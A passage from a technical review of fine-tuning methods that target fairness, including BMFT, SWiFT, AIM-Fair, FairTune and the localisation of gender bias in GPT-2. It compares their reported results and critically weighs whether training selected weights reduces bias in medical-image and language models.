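$$B=\left|\bar p_{0,1}-\bar p_{1,1}\right|+\left|\bar p_{0,0}-\bar p_{1,0}\right|$$

This is an equalised odds gap with probabilities in place of yes-or-no predictions and with the two differences added. The researchers then estimate how strongly each weight $\theta_i$ affects $B$, and how strongly it affects the prediction loss, by squaring the derivatives and averaging them over the balanced data:

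$$I_i^{\text{bias}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial B}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right],\qquad I_i^{\text{task}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Both quantities have the form of a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how sharply a model's output depends on a parameter. The update mask lets a weight change if its ratio of bias importance to task importance exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

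$$M_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } I_i^{\text{bias}}/I_i^{\text{task}}>\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold selects a fixed share of the weights to train. For ResNet-50, the chosen share was half, which was the end of the range tested. That is about 12 million of the encoder's weights, so BMFT restricts training far less than last-layer retraining does.

A high score does not show that a weight caused the gap. Squaring the derivative removes its sign, so a weight that reduces the gap can score as highly as one that widens it. The score also describes only the effect of small changes to one weight at a time.

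Fine-tuning takes five epochs (passes through the data), a tenth of the original training, split equally between two stages. In the first, the selected encoder weights train on the balanced data while the rest of the encoder stays frozen. In the second, the researchers freeze the whole encoder, reset the head to zero and train it to minimise $L_{\text{task}}+0.02\,B$.

The table gives AUC and then the equalised odds gap on three sets of skin images from other sources.

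| Weights trained | Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | DDI, skin tone | Atlas, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.521 / 0.175 | 0.646 / 0.129 | 0.614 / 0.035 |
| All | 0.522 / 0.151 | 0.618 / 0.206 | 0.655 / 0.030 |
| Last layer | 0.513 / 0.145 | 0.561 / 0.120 | 0.589 / 0.004 |
| BMFT's selection, then the head | 0.637 / 0.006 | 0.736 / 0.075 | 0.876 / 0.004 |

BMFT had the highest AUC on all three datasets, and its gap on Fitzpatrick-17k was almost zero. It may have reached that gap partly by rarely predicting cancer in either group, since its accuracy there was 86.5%, slightly below the 87.0% that comes from calling every image benign. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so the rise from 0.521 to 0.637 is better evidence of a real improvement than the gap is.

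On a fourth dataset, PAD-UFES-20, none of the ResNet-50 versions ranked patients much better than chance, and BMFT's gaps were wider than the original model's for both skin tone and sex. The comparison with full fine-tuning was also uneven, because full fine-tuning used all the separate images and BMFT used only the balanced subset.

### Graded updates in SWiFT

Yan and colleagues built SWiFT, with its graded mask, as a successor to BMFT. They rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 within each layer, an operation written here as $N$, and set

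$$M_i=\tanh\left(\frac{N(I_i^{\text{bias}})}{N(I_i^{\text{task}})}\right)$$

Tanh maps any positive ratio to a value between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each weight's gradient by its mask value. If a weight's rescaled task score is ten times its bias score, it keeps a tenth of its gradient. If the two scores are equal, it keeps 76%, and if the bias score is three times as large, it keeps more than 99%. Most weights therefore remain trainable.

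SWiFT follows the same order of stages as BMFT. The objective focuses almost entirely on the bias measure while the encoder trains and on prediction while the head trains. SWiFT also resets only part of the head, setting weights with above-average mask values to zero and leaving the rest at their learned values.

The balanced set held about 3,600 skin images for skin tone and 11,000 for sex. It held 10,360 chest X-rays for age and 14,950 for sex. In the skin-tone task, 700 images were enough to improve on the original model in both AUC and fairness, and the results levelled off at about 1,400 images.

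Yan and colleagues repeated every experiment on five splits of the data. They also gave full fine-tuning the same balanced data and a fairness penalty, a comparison that Mao and colleagues had left out. The table shows AUC and then the equalised odds gap for ResNet-50.

| Weights trained | Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | DDI, skin tone | Atlas, sex | CheXpert, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.586 / 0.159 | 0.601 / 0.113 | 0.788 / 0.031 | 0.871 / 0.051 |
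| All | 0.587 / 0.123 | 0.580 / 0.128 | 0.779 / 0.040 | 0.869 / 0.044 |
| Last layer | 0.571 / 0.113 | 0.590 / 0.088 | 0.774 / 0.024 | 0.867 / 0.056 |
| BMFT | 0.651 / 0.114 | 0.610 / 0.094 | 0.787 / 0.014 | 0.870 / 0.038 |
| SWiFT | 0.668 / 0.096 | 0.625 / 0.064 | 0.789 / 0.010 | 0.873 / 0.025 |

SWiFT did best in every column. Its lead in AUC on Fitzpatrick-17k is much larger than the variation between splits, which was about 0.013. Its lead in fairness is less secure, because its fairness gap of 0.096 varied by 0.026 between splits and last-layer retraining was only 0.017 behind. With a different network, DenseNet-121, the age gap on CheXpert was 0.048 before fine-tuning, 0.045 after full fine-tuning and 0.042 after SWiFT, with a variation of about 0.01. The best skin model's AUC of 0.668 means it still ranks a benign lesion and a melanoma in the wrong order about a third of the time.

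In the table's new test of BMFT, the gap on Fitzpatrick-17k was 0.114, which is no better than last-layer retraining and about twenty times the 0.006 in the original paper. The new test was not an exact repeat, because the two studies split the data differently and trained the original model for different lengths of time. But a result that changes this much under such differences is not reliable.

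Yan and colleagues also removed parts of SWiFT to see which ones mattered. On Fitzpatrick-17k, neither training only the encoder (AUC 0.605, gap 0.125) nor training only the head (AUC 0.586, gap 0.146) performed nearly as well as the combination.

Resetting part of the head had a surprisingly large effect. Without the reset, the AUC on Fitzpatrick-17k fell from 0.668 to 0.608, and the age gap on CheXpert rose from 0.025 to 0.044, matching full fine-tuning on the same data. On CheXpert, graded updates to 23 million encoder weights gave no visible gain in fairness until the researchers also reset the right part of a small head. The scoring still contributed, because the mask determined which head weights to reset, but most of the benefit on this task came from the last layer.

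### Other ways of using the scores

Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, also use Fisher information, but they look for weights that matter for both men and women. They score the rows of the last layer's weight matrix separately for each group and average the two sets of scores. They then replace the matrix with the product of two thin matrices, chosen to reproduce the high-scoring rows most accurately, and fine-tune only these two matrices. They call this weight importance neutralisation.

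Weight importance neutralisation was tested on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Prediction error, based on the F1 score, fell from 16.2% to 15.8%, and the equalised odds gap (here the sum of the two differences) fell from 0.223 to 0.197. Fine-tuning with a medium-strength equalised odds penalty reduced the gap much further, to 0.150, but raised the error to 17.4%. Weight importance neutralisation therefore improves both measures slightly while training only 46 weights instead of 742, but someone who needs a fairer model would still choose the penalty.

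The same paper shows that fine-tuning a fair model can undo its fairness. A strong equalised odds penalty in the first round of training brought the gap down to 0.008, but ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer on new data from the same census then raised it to 0.186.

Software engineers also repair neural networks by locating faulty weights. *FairFLRep* (2025) applies this method to fairness. It ranks individual weights by how much they contribute to unfair predictions, then corrects them. It reports that this improves fairness and preserves accuracy.

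### Comparing gradients on real and generated faces

The methods so far need a label for the sensitive attribute of every image in the fine-tuning set. *AIM-Fair* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating the images. The researchers ask GPT-4 to write varied descriptions of, say, smiling men, and use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to turn these into pictures. Because the descriptions specify the group, the researchers can generate the same number of faces for each group.

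Generated faces look different from photographs, however, and a model that trains on them may get worse at classifying real people. The method therefore looks for weights that respond strongly to bias and weakly to the difference in appearance. It computes the average gradient of the prediction loss on three datasets:

- $g_R$, on the real, biased photographs;
- $g_S$, on generated faces with the same bias as the real ones;
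- $g_F$, on generated faces with equally many from every group.

It then compares them for each parameter $j$:

$$\Delta_j^{\text{look}}=\left|g_{R,j}-g_{S,j}\right|,\qquad \Delta_j^{\text{bias}}=\left|g_{S,j}-g_{F,j}\right|$$

The real photographs and the biased generated faces have the same bias, so a difference between their gradients should come from how the images look. The two generated sets look alike, so a difference between their gradients should come from bias. The researchers select the $k$ parameters with the smallest $\Delta^{\text{look}}$ and the $k$ with the largest $\Delta^{\text{bias}}$. They then use the balanced faces to fine-tune only the parameters that appear in both groups.

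A "parameter" here is a whole array, such as all the filters in one layer, and a standard ResNet-18 has 62 of them. The best results came with $k=55$, which Zhao and colleagues put at about 88% of the model. AIM-Fair trains only the arrays that appear on both of its lists of $k$. Two lists of 55 out of 62 must share at least 48 arrays, so it freezes at most 14 and is close to full fine-tuning.

In the experiments, 90% of the training photographs came from the majority pairings of label and group. One task was to predict whether a person in CelebA is smiling, with age as the sensitive attribute. Another was to predict the sex of a person in UTKFace, where the sensitive attribute was whether the person is white. The table gives overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the equalised odds gap, all in percentage points and averaged over ten runs.

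| Weights trained on generated faces | CelebA, smiling | UTKFace, sex |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.2 / 78.7 / 17.4 | 88.9 / 79.6 / 16.6 |
| Last layer | 90.1 / 85.2 / 8.6 | 88.4 / 81.1 / 10.6 |
| Best single block | 90.3 / 87.3 / 7.3 | 89.0 / 83.1 / 6.5 |
| All except one block | 88.7 / 86.6 / 5.3 | 87.4 / 83.6 / 4.8 |
| All | 87.9 / 86.0 / 4.4 | 87.9 / 83.0 / 5.4 |
| AIM-Fair's selection | 90.2 / 87.8 / 5.4 | 88.3 / 84.3 / 4.8 |

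Training one block gave the best accuracy, while freezing one block and training the rest gave lower accuracy but a narrower gap. We would expect this trade-off, because each extra trainable weight lets the model learn more from the balanced faces but also more about their artificial look. AIM-Fair did better than a compromise between the two. On the smiling task, it nearly matched the accuracy of training one block and the gap of freezing one. Full fine-tuning still had the smallest gap on that task, but it lost 2.4 points of accuracy.

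When sex was the sensitive attribute in the smiling task, the gap was 17.5 points with last-layer retraining, 6.8 with full fine-tuning and 6.1 with AIM-Fair. AIM-Fair's result depended on how closely the bias in the generated faces matched the bias in the photographs. Minority pairings made up 10% of the real data. When they made up 20% of the biased generated set, AIM-Fair's gap was 7.3 points, and at 40% it was 8.8. Both gaps were wider than with full fine-tuning, although AIM-Fair's accuracy and worst-group accuracy stayed slightly higher. Matching the bias requires a good estimate of how uneven the real data are, which is hard to get without group labels.

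Zhao and colleagues also describe a failure. When the task was to predict a person's sex, with age as the sensitive attribute, the original model was already 97.2% accurate and had a gap of 5.4 points. AIM-Fair reduced the gap to 3.0 points but lowered accuracy to 96.0%, below the 96.5% of full fine-tuning. They suggest that when a model is highly accurate in every group, the gradients no longer separate sensitivity to bias from sensitivity to appearance.

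### Attention heads behind gender bias in GPT-2

In a language model, an attention head is a more natural unit to search for than a single weight. Each head copies information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that lead the model to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he".

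They used 5,083 such sentences, built from 17 templates and 299 professions. Each is paired with a sentence that replaces the profession with a word for the gender opposite to its stereotype, so "The nurse said that" becomes "The man said that". All three search methods run the model on the original sentence while swapping in internal outputs from the paired sentence.

Causal mediation analysis swaps one head at a time. Let $r(x)$ be the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the stereotypical one, and let $r_i(x)$ be the same ratio after swapping head $i$. The head's effect is

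$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_i(x)}{r(x)}-1\right]$$

If swapping a head triples the ratio on average, its effect is 2. The researchers kept the ten heads with the largest effects.

Automated circuit discovery removes each connection between components in turn and restores it only if the removal changes the pronoun probabilities by more than a set amount. DiffMask+, which Chintam and colleagues developed, gives every head a setting between 0 (its own output) and 1 (the swapped output). It trains all 144 settings together to reverse the pronoun, with penalties for swapping the output of many heads and for changing the model's other predictions. Unlike testing heads one by one, this accounts for heads that work in combination.

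Five heads were in the top ten for all three methods. Most of the heads were in the last four layers. Three random sets of ten would share about 0.05 heads on average, so chance does not explain the agreement. But all three methods used the same sentences and swapping technique, so their agreement does not show that the same heads cause other kinds of gender bias.

Chintam and colleagues then fine-tuned various parts of the model, without a fairness penalty, on about 25,800 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They measured damage to general ability by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The bias scores are the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.50 is ideal. CrowS-Pairs covers a broad range of gender stereotypes, and WinoBias covers those about occupations.

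| Parts trained | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Whole model | 34.2 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Attention in the last four layers | 26.7 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Ten random heads | 27.7 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Heads from causal mediation | 27.6 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Heads from DiffMask+ | 27.8 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Fine-tuning the whole model raised perplexity by 44%, compared with about 17% for training ten attention heads. Training random heads raised it no more than training the chosen ones, so the smaller increase came from training few heads, regardless of which ones. The choice did matter on CrowS-Pairs, where only the chosen heads reduced bias. On WinoBias, they did slightly worse than the random heads, and training the whole model or all the attention in the last four layers reduced bias the most. A method that targets the source of gender bias should have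 reduced it on both tests.

In an earlier study, *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, Joniak and Aizawa (2022) found a less clear pattern in BERT, another language model. They froze every weight and trained only a set of on-off gates, each of which removes a block of weights from an attention head when closed. The objective was to separate gendered words such as "man" from stereotyped ones such as "doctor". When the gates covered small blocks, training completely closed off at most eight of the 144 heads, and they concluded that the bias may be spread over many heads. In other runs, most of the heads that training removed were in the middle layers.

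Removing weights also made the model much worse at language tasks. The original BERT scored 79.3 on GLUE, a collection of such tasks, and preferred the stereotype 62.8% of the time. The versions that preferred it close to 50% of the time scored between 62 and 68 on GLUE. Some of them did no better than chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Joniak and Aizawa acknowledge that the debiasing objective itself may have caused the damage.

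### Do chosen weights beat random ones?

The three image studies each compared their selection of weights with a random one. The table gives utility (AUC for the skin images, accuracy for the faces), then the equalised odds gap.

| Method and test | Random selection | Chosen selection |
|---|---|---|
| BMFT: DDI, skin tone | 0.581 / 0.119 | 0.736 / 0.075 |
| BMFT: Atlas, sex | 0.629 / 0.011 | 0.876 / 0.004 |
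| SWiFT: Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | 0.615 / 0.128 | 0.668 / 0.096 |
| SWiFT: Atlas, sex | 0.787 / 0.017 | 0.789 / 0.010 |
| AIM-Fair: smiling, sex | 0.893 / 0.091 | 0.890 / 0.061 |
| AIM-Fair: smiling, age | 0.890 / 0.060 | 0.902 / 0.054 |
| AIM-Fair: UTKFace, ethnicity | 0.879 / 0.054 | 0.883 / 0.048 |

Training the chosen weights gave a smaller gap in all seven comparisons and higher utility in six, which is fairly good evidence that the scores contain some information about bias. The size of the advantage is harder to judge. The largest differences come from BMFT, whose results changed most in the later test. SWiFT's difference of 0.007 on Atlas is about as large as the variation between splits. Changing only the number of generated faces moved AIM-Fair's gap by about a point, which is more than its lead over random selection in two of the three tests.

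The random and computed selections were not always equal in size either. SWiFT's random mask draws values uniformly between 0 and 1, so it halves the gradient on average, while the computed mask has no fixed average. AIM-Fair made a fair comparison by testing random selections of 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% and reporting the best result.

On Atlas, the all-or-nothing mask had a larger gap (0.023) than the random mask (0.017), which does not support Yan and colleagues' statement that both this mask and their graded one beat the random one. Simply choosing the weights by hand can also give a gap close to BMFT's. In the BMFT study, training only the normalisation layers gave a gap of 0.005 on Atlas, compared with 0.004 for BMFT, though with a much lower AUC.

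Research on fine-tuning outside fairness suggests that random baselines need care. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that language models with randomly chosen trainable weights perform on a par with standard methods, but that very sparse random masks needed far larger learning rates than usual, up to 0.1. A random mask can therefore look worse than it is if it is trained at a learning rate tuned for another method. *GEM* (2025) found that choosing which weights to train does help when only 0.1% of them may change. The fairness masks for images free half the weights or more, so the learning rate probably matters less there, but it could matter for a mask that frees only ten of 144 heads.

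### Do the locations agree?

In image models, the selected weights are often near the input. BMFT selected mainly early convolutional layers and normalisation layers, and AIM-Fair selected mostly early layers. This fits the experiment in which Mao and colleagues trained one block at a time, where training the block nearest the input gave the smallest gap. But Zhao and colleagues found that freezing that block and training everything else left the gap unchanged and improved accuracy. If the bias were mainly in that block, freezing it should have made the model less fair.

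The location of the weights that carry bias also changes with the task. SWiFT's mask had its highest values in the early and middle layers for skin tone, and in the deep layers for age on chest X-rays. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because skin tone is a simple visual feature while age is more abstract. This is plausible, but the two models also differed in images, diagnosis and starting accuracy, any of which could have shifted the mask.

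Language models vary in the same way. Chintam and colleagues found most of the attention heads they linked to bias in the last four layers of GPT-2 small, while Vig and others, using different test sentences, had earlier found such heads in the middle layers of GPT-2. Chintam and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset influences which components the search picks out. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) places most bias neurons in the top two layers of the model it examines, but the pattern differs between languages. The overall distribution is most like English's and least like Filipino's.

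Newer studies agree that bias is concentrated in part of the network, but they find that fine-tuning can change which part. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, traced demographic and gender bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2 to a small number of layers. The components involved changed after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning had nothing to do with bias. Removing these components also made the models worse at recognising names and judging grammar, because those tasks rely on some of the same components. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) studied bias between in-groups and out-groups in four models, the largest being Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The bias was again concentrated in certain connections and layers, but the set of connections changed with fine-tuning and with the search method.

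These findings weaken the claim that bias can be removed with little harm to the model, since weights that contribute to the fairness gap may also support abilities that the task loss does not measure. The only ability BMFT and SWiFT take into account is diagnosis. Knowing which weights carry bias may also be of limited help in removing it. Chintam and colleagues cite work by Hase and others, which found that knowing where a language model stored a fact did not predict where an edit would succeed.

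Unstable scores are also a practical problem for SWiFT, which computes its mask once, before fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues list this as a limitation and assume that the scores stay roughly constant over the few epochs of fine-tuning. Anyone using such a mask would need to compute a new one for each sensitive attribute, and probably again after any further training.

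## The case that training fewer weights makes fairness hold on new data

If the weights that carry bias change with the task and with further training, a mask built to find them may soon be out of date. Another argument for freezing weights applies even if bias is not located in particular weights. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that a network that fits every training example looks fair on the training data, even if it is unfair on new data. A network with few trainable weights cannot fit every example, so its fairness on the training data should better predict its fairness on new data. It should also lose fewer of its earlier abilities.

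In *FairTune*, Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) illustrated the problem on PAPILA, a set of 420 retinal photographs for detecting glaucoma. They fine-tuned every weight of ViT-Base, an image network with the same kind of attention layers as a language model. AUC became nearly perfect for both patient groups on the training images, but on the validation images it was lower for one group than the other. They concluded that the bias arises when the model moves from training data to new data, and that limiting how much the weights change should reduce it.

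### A bound on how far fairness can slip

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, derived a limit on how much wider a gap can be on new data than in training. Suppose the training set has $n$ people, $n_0$ in one group and $n_1$ in the other. Let $W$ be the finished weights and $V$ the training inputs with their group memberships. For the demographic parity gap, the simplest form of the limit is

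$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{gap}_{\text{new}}-\text{gap}_{\text{train}}\right]\le\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}\right)^2\right]I(W;V)}$$

The mutual information $I(W;V)$ measures how much information the weights contain about the training examples. With two groups of equal size, the right-hand side is about $\sqrt{8\,I(W;V)/n}$. If one group makes up a tenth of the data, the right-hand side is about 2.8 times as large. Balancing the data therefore tightens the limit even when every weight is trained.

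Freezing weights also tightens this bound on how much the fairness gap can grow on new data. Frozen weights that came from other data contain no information about the new training set, and $k$ free weights of 32 bits each can hold at most $32k$ bits. But the bound is still far too loose to explain the published results. The last layer that Mao and colleagues retrained has about 1,000 weights, and their balanced set has 6,276 photographs. Even if the encoder had not been trained on those photographs, the bound would allow the gap to grow by more than 5, although no gap can exceed 1.

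$I(W;V)$ also depends on more than the number of free weights. Early stopping or a low learning rate can keep $I(W;V)$ small even when every weight is free. The theorem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) requires that the model adapt only weakly to the training data and that no group be vanishingly small, but it sets no condition on the number of free weights.

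Laakom and colleagues also measured how much fairness worsened on new data with COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, using gender as the sensitive attribute. Ordinary training and three fairness penalties all gave a wider gap between genders on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training examples. In some cases a penalty doubled the difference between the training gap and the new-data gap.

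### FairTune's two-level search

FairTune tries many masks and keeps the one that gives the fairest results on validation data. Dutt and colleagues search this way because they do not assume that training fewer weights is always better. A small dataset may need a sparse mask, but the model may have to change more if the new task is unlike the original one.

The inner loop is ordinary fine-tuning under a given mask $M$. Starting from the pre-trained weights $\theta^0$, it finds the change $\Delta$ that minimises the prediction loss:

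$$\Delta^*(M)=\arg\min_{\Delta}\;L_{\text{task}}\left(D_{\text{train}};\,\theta^0+M\odot\Delta\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The outer loop picks the mask:

$$M^*=\arg\min_{M}\;\max_{a}\;L\left(D_{\text{val}}^{a};\,\theta^0+M\odot\Delta^*(M)\right)$$

Here $D_{\text{val}}^{a}$ is the validation data for group $a$, and $L$ is lower when AUC is higher. The search therefore looks for the mask that gives the highest AUC in the group where the model does worst. Only the choice of mask takes fairness into account, so the inner loop has no fairness penalty for the network to overfit.

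ViT-Base has 12 blocks. FairTune gives each block three on-off switches, one each for its attention weights, its normalisation weights and its MLP, a small network that processes each part of the image separately. The 36 switches allow about 69 billion combinations, or masks, and the researchers tried between 40 and 100 per dataset. An algorithm called a tree-structured Parzen estimator proposes each mask, favouring settings that resemble the best ones so far. Successive halving saves time by letting only the best quarter of trials continue at each stage. The search also chooses the learning rate.

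The researchers tested FairTune on seven medical datasets: two of skin images, two of retinal images, and one each of chest X-rays, brain scans and abdominal CT scans. The sensitive attributes were age, sex, race and skin type, which gave 14 pairings of dataset and attribute. The table shows average test AUC and the AUC gap, in percentage points. The weight counts are for a standard ViT-Base and leave out the head, except in the last-layer row.

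| What was trained | Weights (approx.) | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 86 million | 79.9 | 76.7 | 4.6 |
| Attention | 28 million | 81.5 | 77.9 | 5.7 |
| Normalisation | 38,000 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 6.4 |
| Last layer | 1,500 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 7.1 |
| FairTune's mask | varies | 85.7 | 83.1 | 3.6 |

Compared with full fine-tuning, FairTune raised worst-group AUC in all 14 pairings, by 6.4 points on average. It narrowed the gap in ten pairings and widened it in four. The average equalised odds gap fell from 29.5 to 23.9 points, while the demographic parity gap rose from 15.3 to 16.0.

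In the other rows, the gap between groups widened each time fewer weights were trained, and it was widest when only the last layer was trained. This doesn't fit well with the argument from limited capacity. Dutt and colleagues attribute the higher AUC of attention and normalisation tuning to the smaller number of trainable weights, which leaves less room to overfit.

The researchers also ran the search on five of the datasets with overall AUC as its goal. Worst-group AUC was 80.4, against 75.1 for full fine-tuning, so choosing a mask helped even without a fairness goal. The gap between groups was 5.0 points. For full fine-tuning, the gap averages 4.9 across the individual results on those datasets, although the paper's summary gives 3.7. When the search aimed for worst-group AUC instead, the gap fell to 3.4. The mask search made the model more accurate for everyone, and judging the masks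 by fairness narrowed the gap.

With a ViT-Base pretrained on unlabeled images, FairTune raised worst-group AUC by less but narrowed the gap by more. Its worst-group AUC was 80.6, against 77.0 for full fine-tuning, and its gap was 4.6, against 7.7. The standard partial methods had slightly narrower gaps than full fine-tuning, between 6.9 and 7.3, but lower worst-group AUCs, between 71.2 and 75.5.

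### Which masks the search chose

No single mask was best in every case. The search selected some components for training in about half of the cases and froze them in the rest. Dutt and colleagues take this as a sign that each dataset and attribute needs its own mask. The same pattern would also appear if those components made no difference and the search set them more or less at random. With at most 100 trials among billions of possible masks, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

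The search regularly froze the first normalisation layer and the last four MLPs when the goal was worst-group AUC, but it was more likely to train those MLPs when the goal was overall AUC. This suggests that fine-tuning the late layers raises average accuracy at the expense of one group, but the researchers did not test that directly.

### What the search costs, and whether it overfits

On the Fitzpatrick skin images, the full search took 48 GPU-hours, compared with about one for a single fine-tuning run and 14 for tuning the learning rate for full fine-tuning. On CheXpert, the researchers limited computing time by searching on a tenth of the images and then applying the chosen mask to the full training set.

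When many trials are compared on a small validation set, the best score can be due to luck. PAPILA's validation set, a tenth of the dataset, has 42 photographs. In the CT dataset, where the task is to predict heart disease, the validation set has 843 scans from the younger patients, but only 13 are from people who developed the disease. With so few cases, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.08. Every mask is tested on the same 13 patients, so comparisons between masks are less noisy than that standard error implies, but a search over 100 trials can still pick a mask that happens to work well on those patients.

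The gains carried over to separate test data, so they cannot all be due to luck on the validation sets. But the test sets are also small, with 84 photographs in PAPILA and 25 cases of heart disease among the younger CT patients, so the size of the advantage on those datasets is uncertain.

The search raised worst-group AUC less on the small PAPILA dataset (by 4.0 points for age and 1.4 for sex) than on HAM10000, a skin dataset with 9,948 images (by 10.9 and 8.1). This is the opposite of what one would expect if small datasets suffer most from overfitting.

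### Updating only the normalisation statistics

Choosing weights by kind needs no search. Ramapuram, Busbridge and Webb (2021), in *Evaluating the fairness of fine-tuning strategies in self-supervised learning*, studied batch normalisation, a step that keeps the values inside an image network on a steady scale. For each channel of a layer, it computes

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

The statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, which the network tracks as running averages over the images it processes. The scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ are ordinary weights that gradient descent adjusts. Updating only the statistics requires no labels, because the averages change as new images pass through the network.

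The researchers pretrained a ResNet-50 on the CelebA training photographs without labels, using SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. They then used the labels to fit a linear head for all 40 attributes, and varied which other weights could change. They used no fairness objective or balancing.

The performance measure is F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. The score for each pair of attributes is the lower of two F1 scores for predicting one attribute, one among people with the other attribute and one among people without it. The table gives the median over the attributes that define the groups, then the results when the groups are men and women. Skip connections are paths that carry a signal around a block of layers.

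| What changed besides the head | Worst-group F1, all attributes | Worst-group F1, sex | F1 gap, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Statistics | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Statistics, scales and offsets | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Statistics and skip connections | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| All weights | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

Updating the statistics closed most of the gap with full fine-tuning. It was 4.4 times faster to train and changed only 0.35% of the parameters. Also training the skip connections raised that share to 12.3% and saved much less time.

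Most of this is a gain in utility. The median gap across all attributes stayed at about 0.04 when the statistics changed, so the worst-off groups improved because every group did, although the gap between men and women did shrink. Full fine-tuning was still slightly better on every measure in the table. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the limited-capacity argument, though training on 162,770 labelled photographs reduced the risk of overfitting.

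The frozen network may also have been unusually weak because its statistics were wrong for the task. SimCLR alters its training images heavily, so the averages it stores may not suit unaltered photographs. Updating the statistics has helped less in other settings. *K for the Price of 1* (2018) reports that updating them lowered the accuracy of a retrained last layer on three of four image datasets, including a drop from 51.4% to 43.6% on photographs of cars. When the scales and offsets were trained too, accuracy on the cars rose to 75.9%. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) found no reliable benefit on ImageNet, even for networks trained on heavily altered images. Neither paper measured fairness.

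### Tuning under 1% of GPT-2

Language models have a similar step, layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers that represent each word and then applies a learned scale and offset. In GPT-2 small, these scales and offsets make up 38,000 of 124 million weights. In *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022) first trained only those weights. To the weights they trained, they then added the position embeddings, which encode each word's position in the text, and then the word embeddings, which encode the words themselves.

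The researchers trained every version with ordinary next-word prediction on the same 3,680 sentences, in which stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements or masculine and feminine pronouns were about equally common. They then tested each version on StereoSet, which offers three ways to fill a blank: a stereotype, its opposite and nonsense. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a sensible answer above the nonsense. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite, and 50 is ideal. The table gives averages over ten runs.

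| What was trained | Share of weights | Language score | Stereotype score | Loss on held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 91.1 | 61.9 | 4.22 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.03% | 92.3 | 61.2 | 3.32 |
| Plus position embeddings | 0.66% | 92.3 | 61.0 | 3.32 |
| Plus word embeddings | 31.68% | 90.2 | 60.9 | 3.33 |
| All weights | 100% | 91.2 | 61.4 | 3.06 |

Training 0.66% of the weights did as well as training all of them, but neither lowered the stereotype score much. It fell by 0.9 points when it needed to fall by 11.9. The two versions differed by 0.4 points, which is less than the spread between runs. On gender alone, training layer normalisation lowered the score from 62.7 to 60.1, but training the word embeddings as well raised it to 64.7.

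These numbers give little support to the claim that small updates prevent forgetting, because full fine-tuning didn't lower the language score either. But that score is an easy test, since the model only has to prefer a sensible word to nonsense. Chintam and colleagues used a more sensitive test, perplexity on Wikipedia text, and found clear damage when they fine-tuned all of GPT-2 small on other sentences. Forgetting also varies between models. In *TabTune*, accuracy after full fine-tuning was only 0.458 for one tabular-data model, TabICL, but 0.873 for another, TabPFN.

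Overfitting doesn't explain the results either. The fully trained model had the lowest loss on held-out sentences from the same collection, so it had learned the balanced text best, yet it showed no less bias on StereoSet. Gira and colleagues infer that the prejudice is in a small part of GPT-2, but this doesn't follow, because changing a few weights can alter how a network uses information stored elsewhere.

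Training 0.66% of the weights, the smallest update, took 9 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 13 for full fine-tuning. But it used six passes instead of two, so by those figures it took about twice as long in total.

### Tests that vary the number of weights

Newer studies allow a closer check by varying how many weights are trained while keeping the data and objective the same. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) froze Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder, and trained three kinds of module on its output to detect eight conditions. The smallest was a linear head for each condition, with about 6,000 weights in total. The next added a small network with 598,280 weights. The largest, attention pooling, had 37.8 million weights and combined information from four layers of the encoder.

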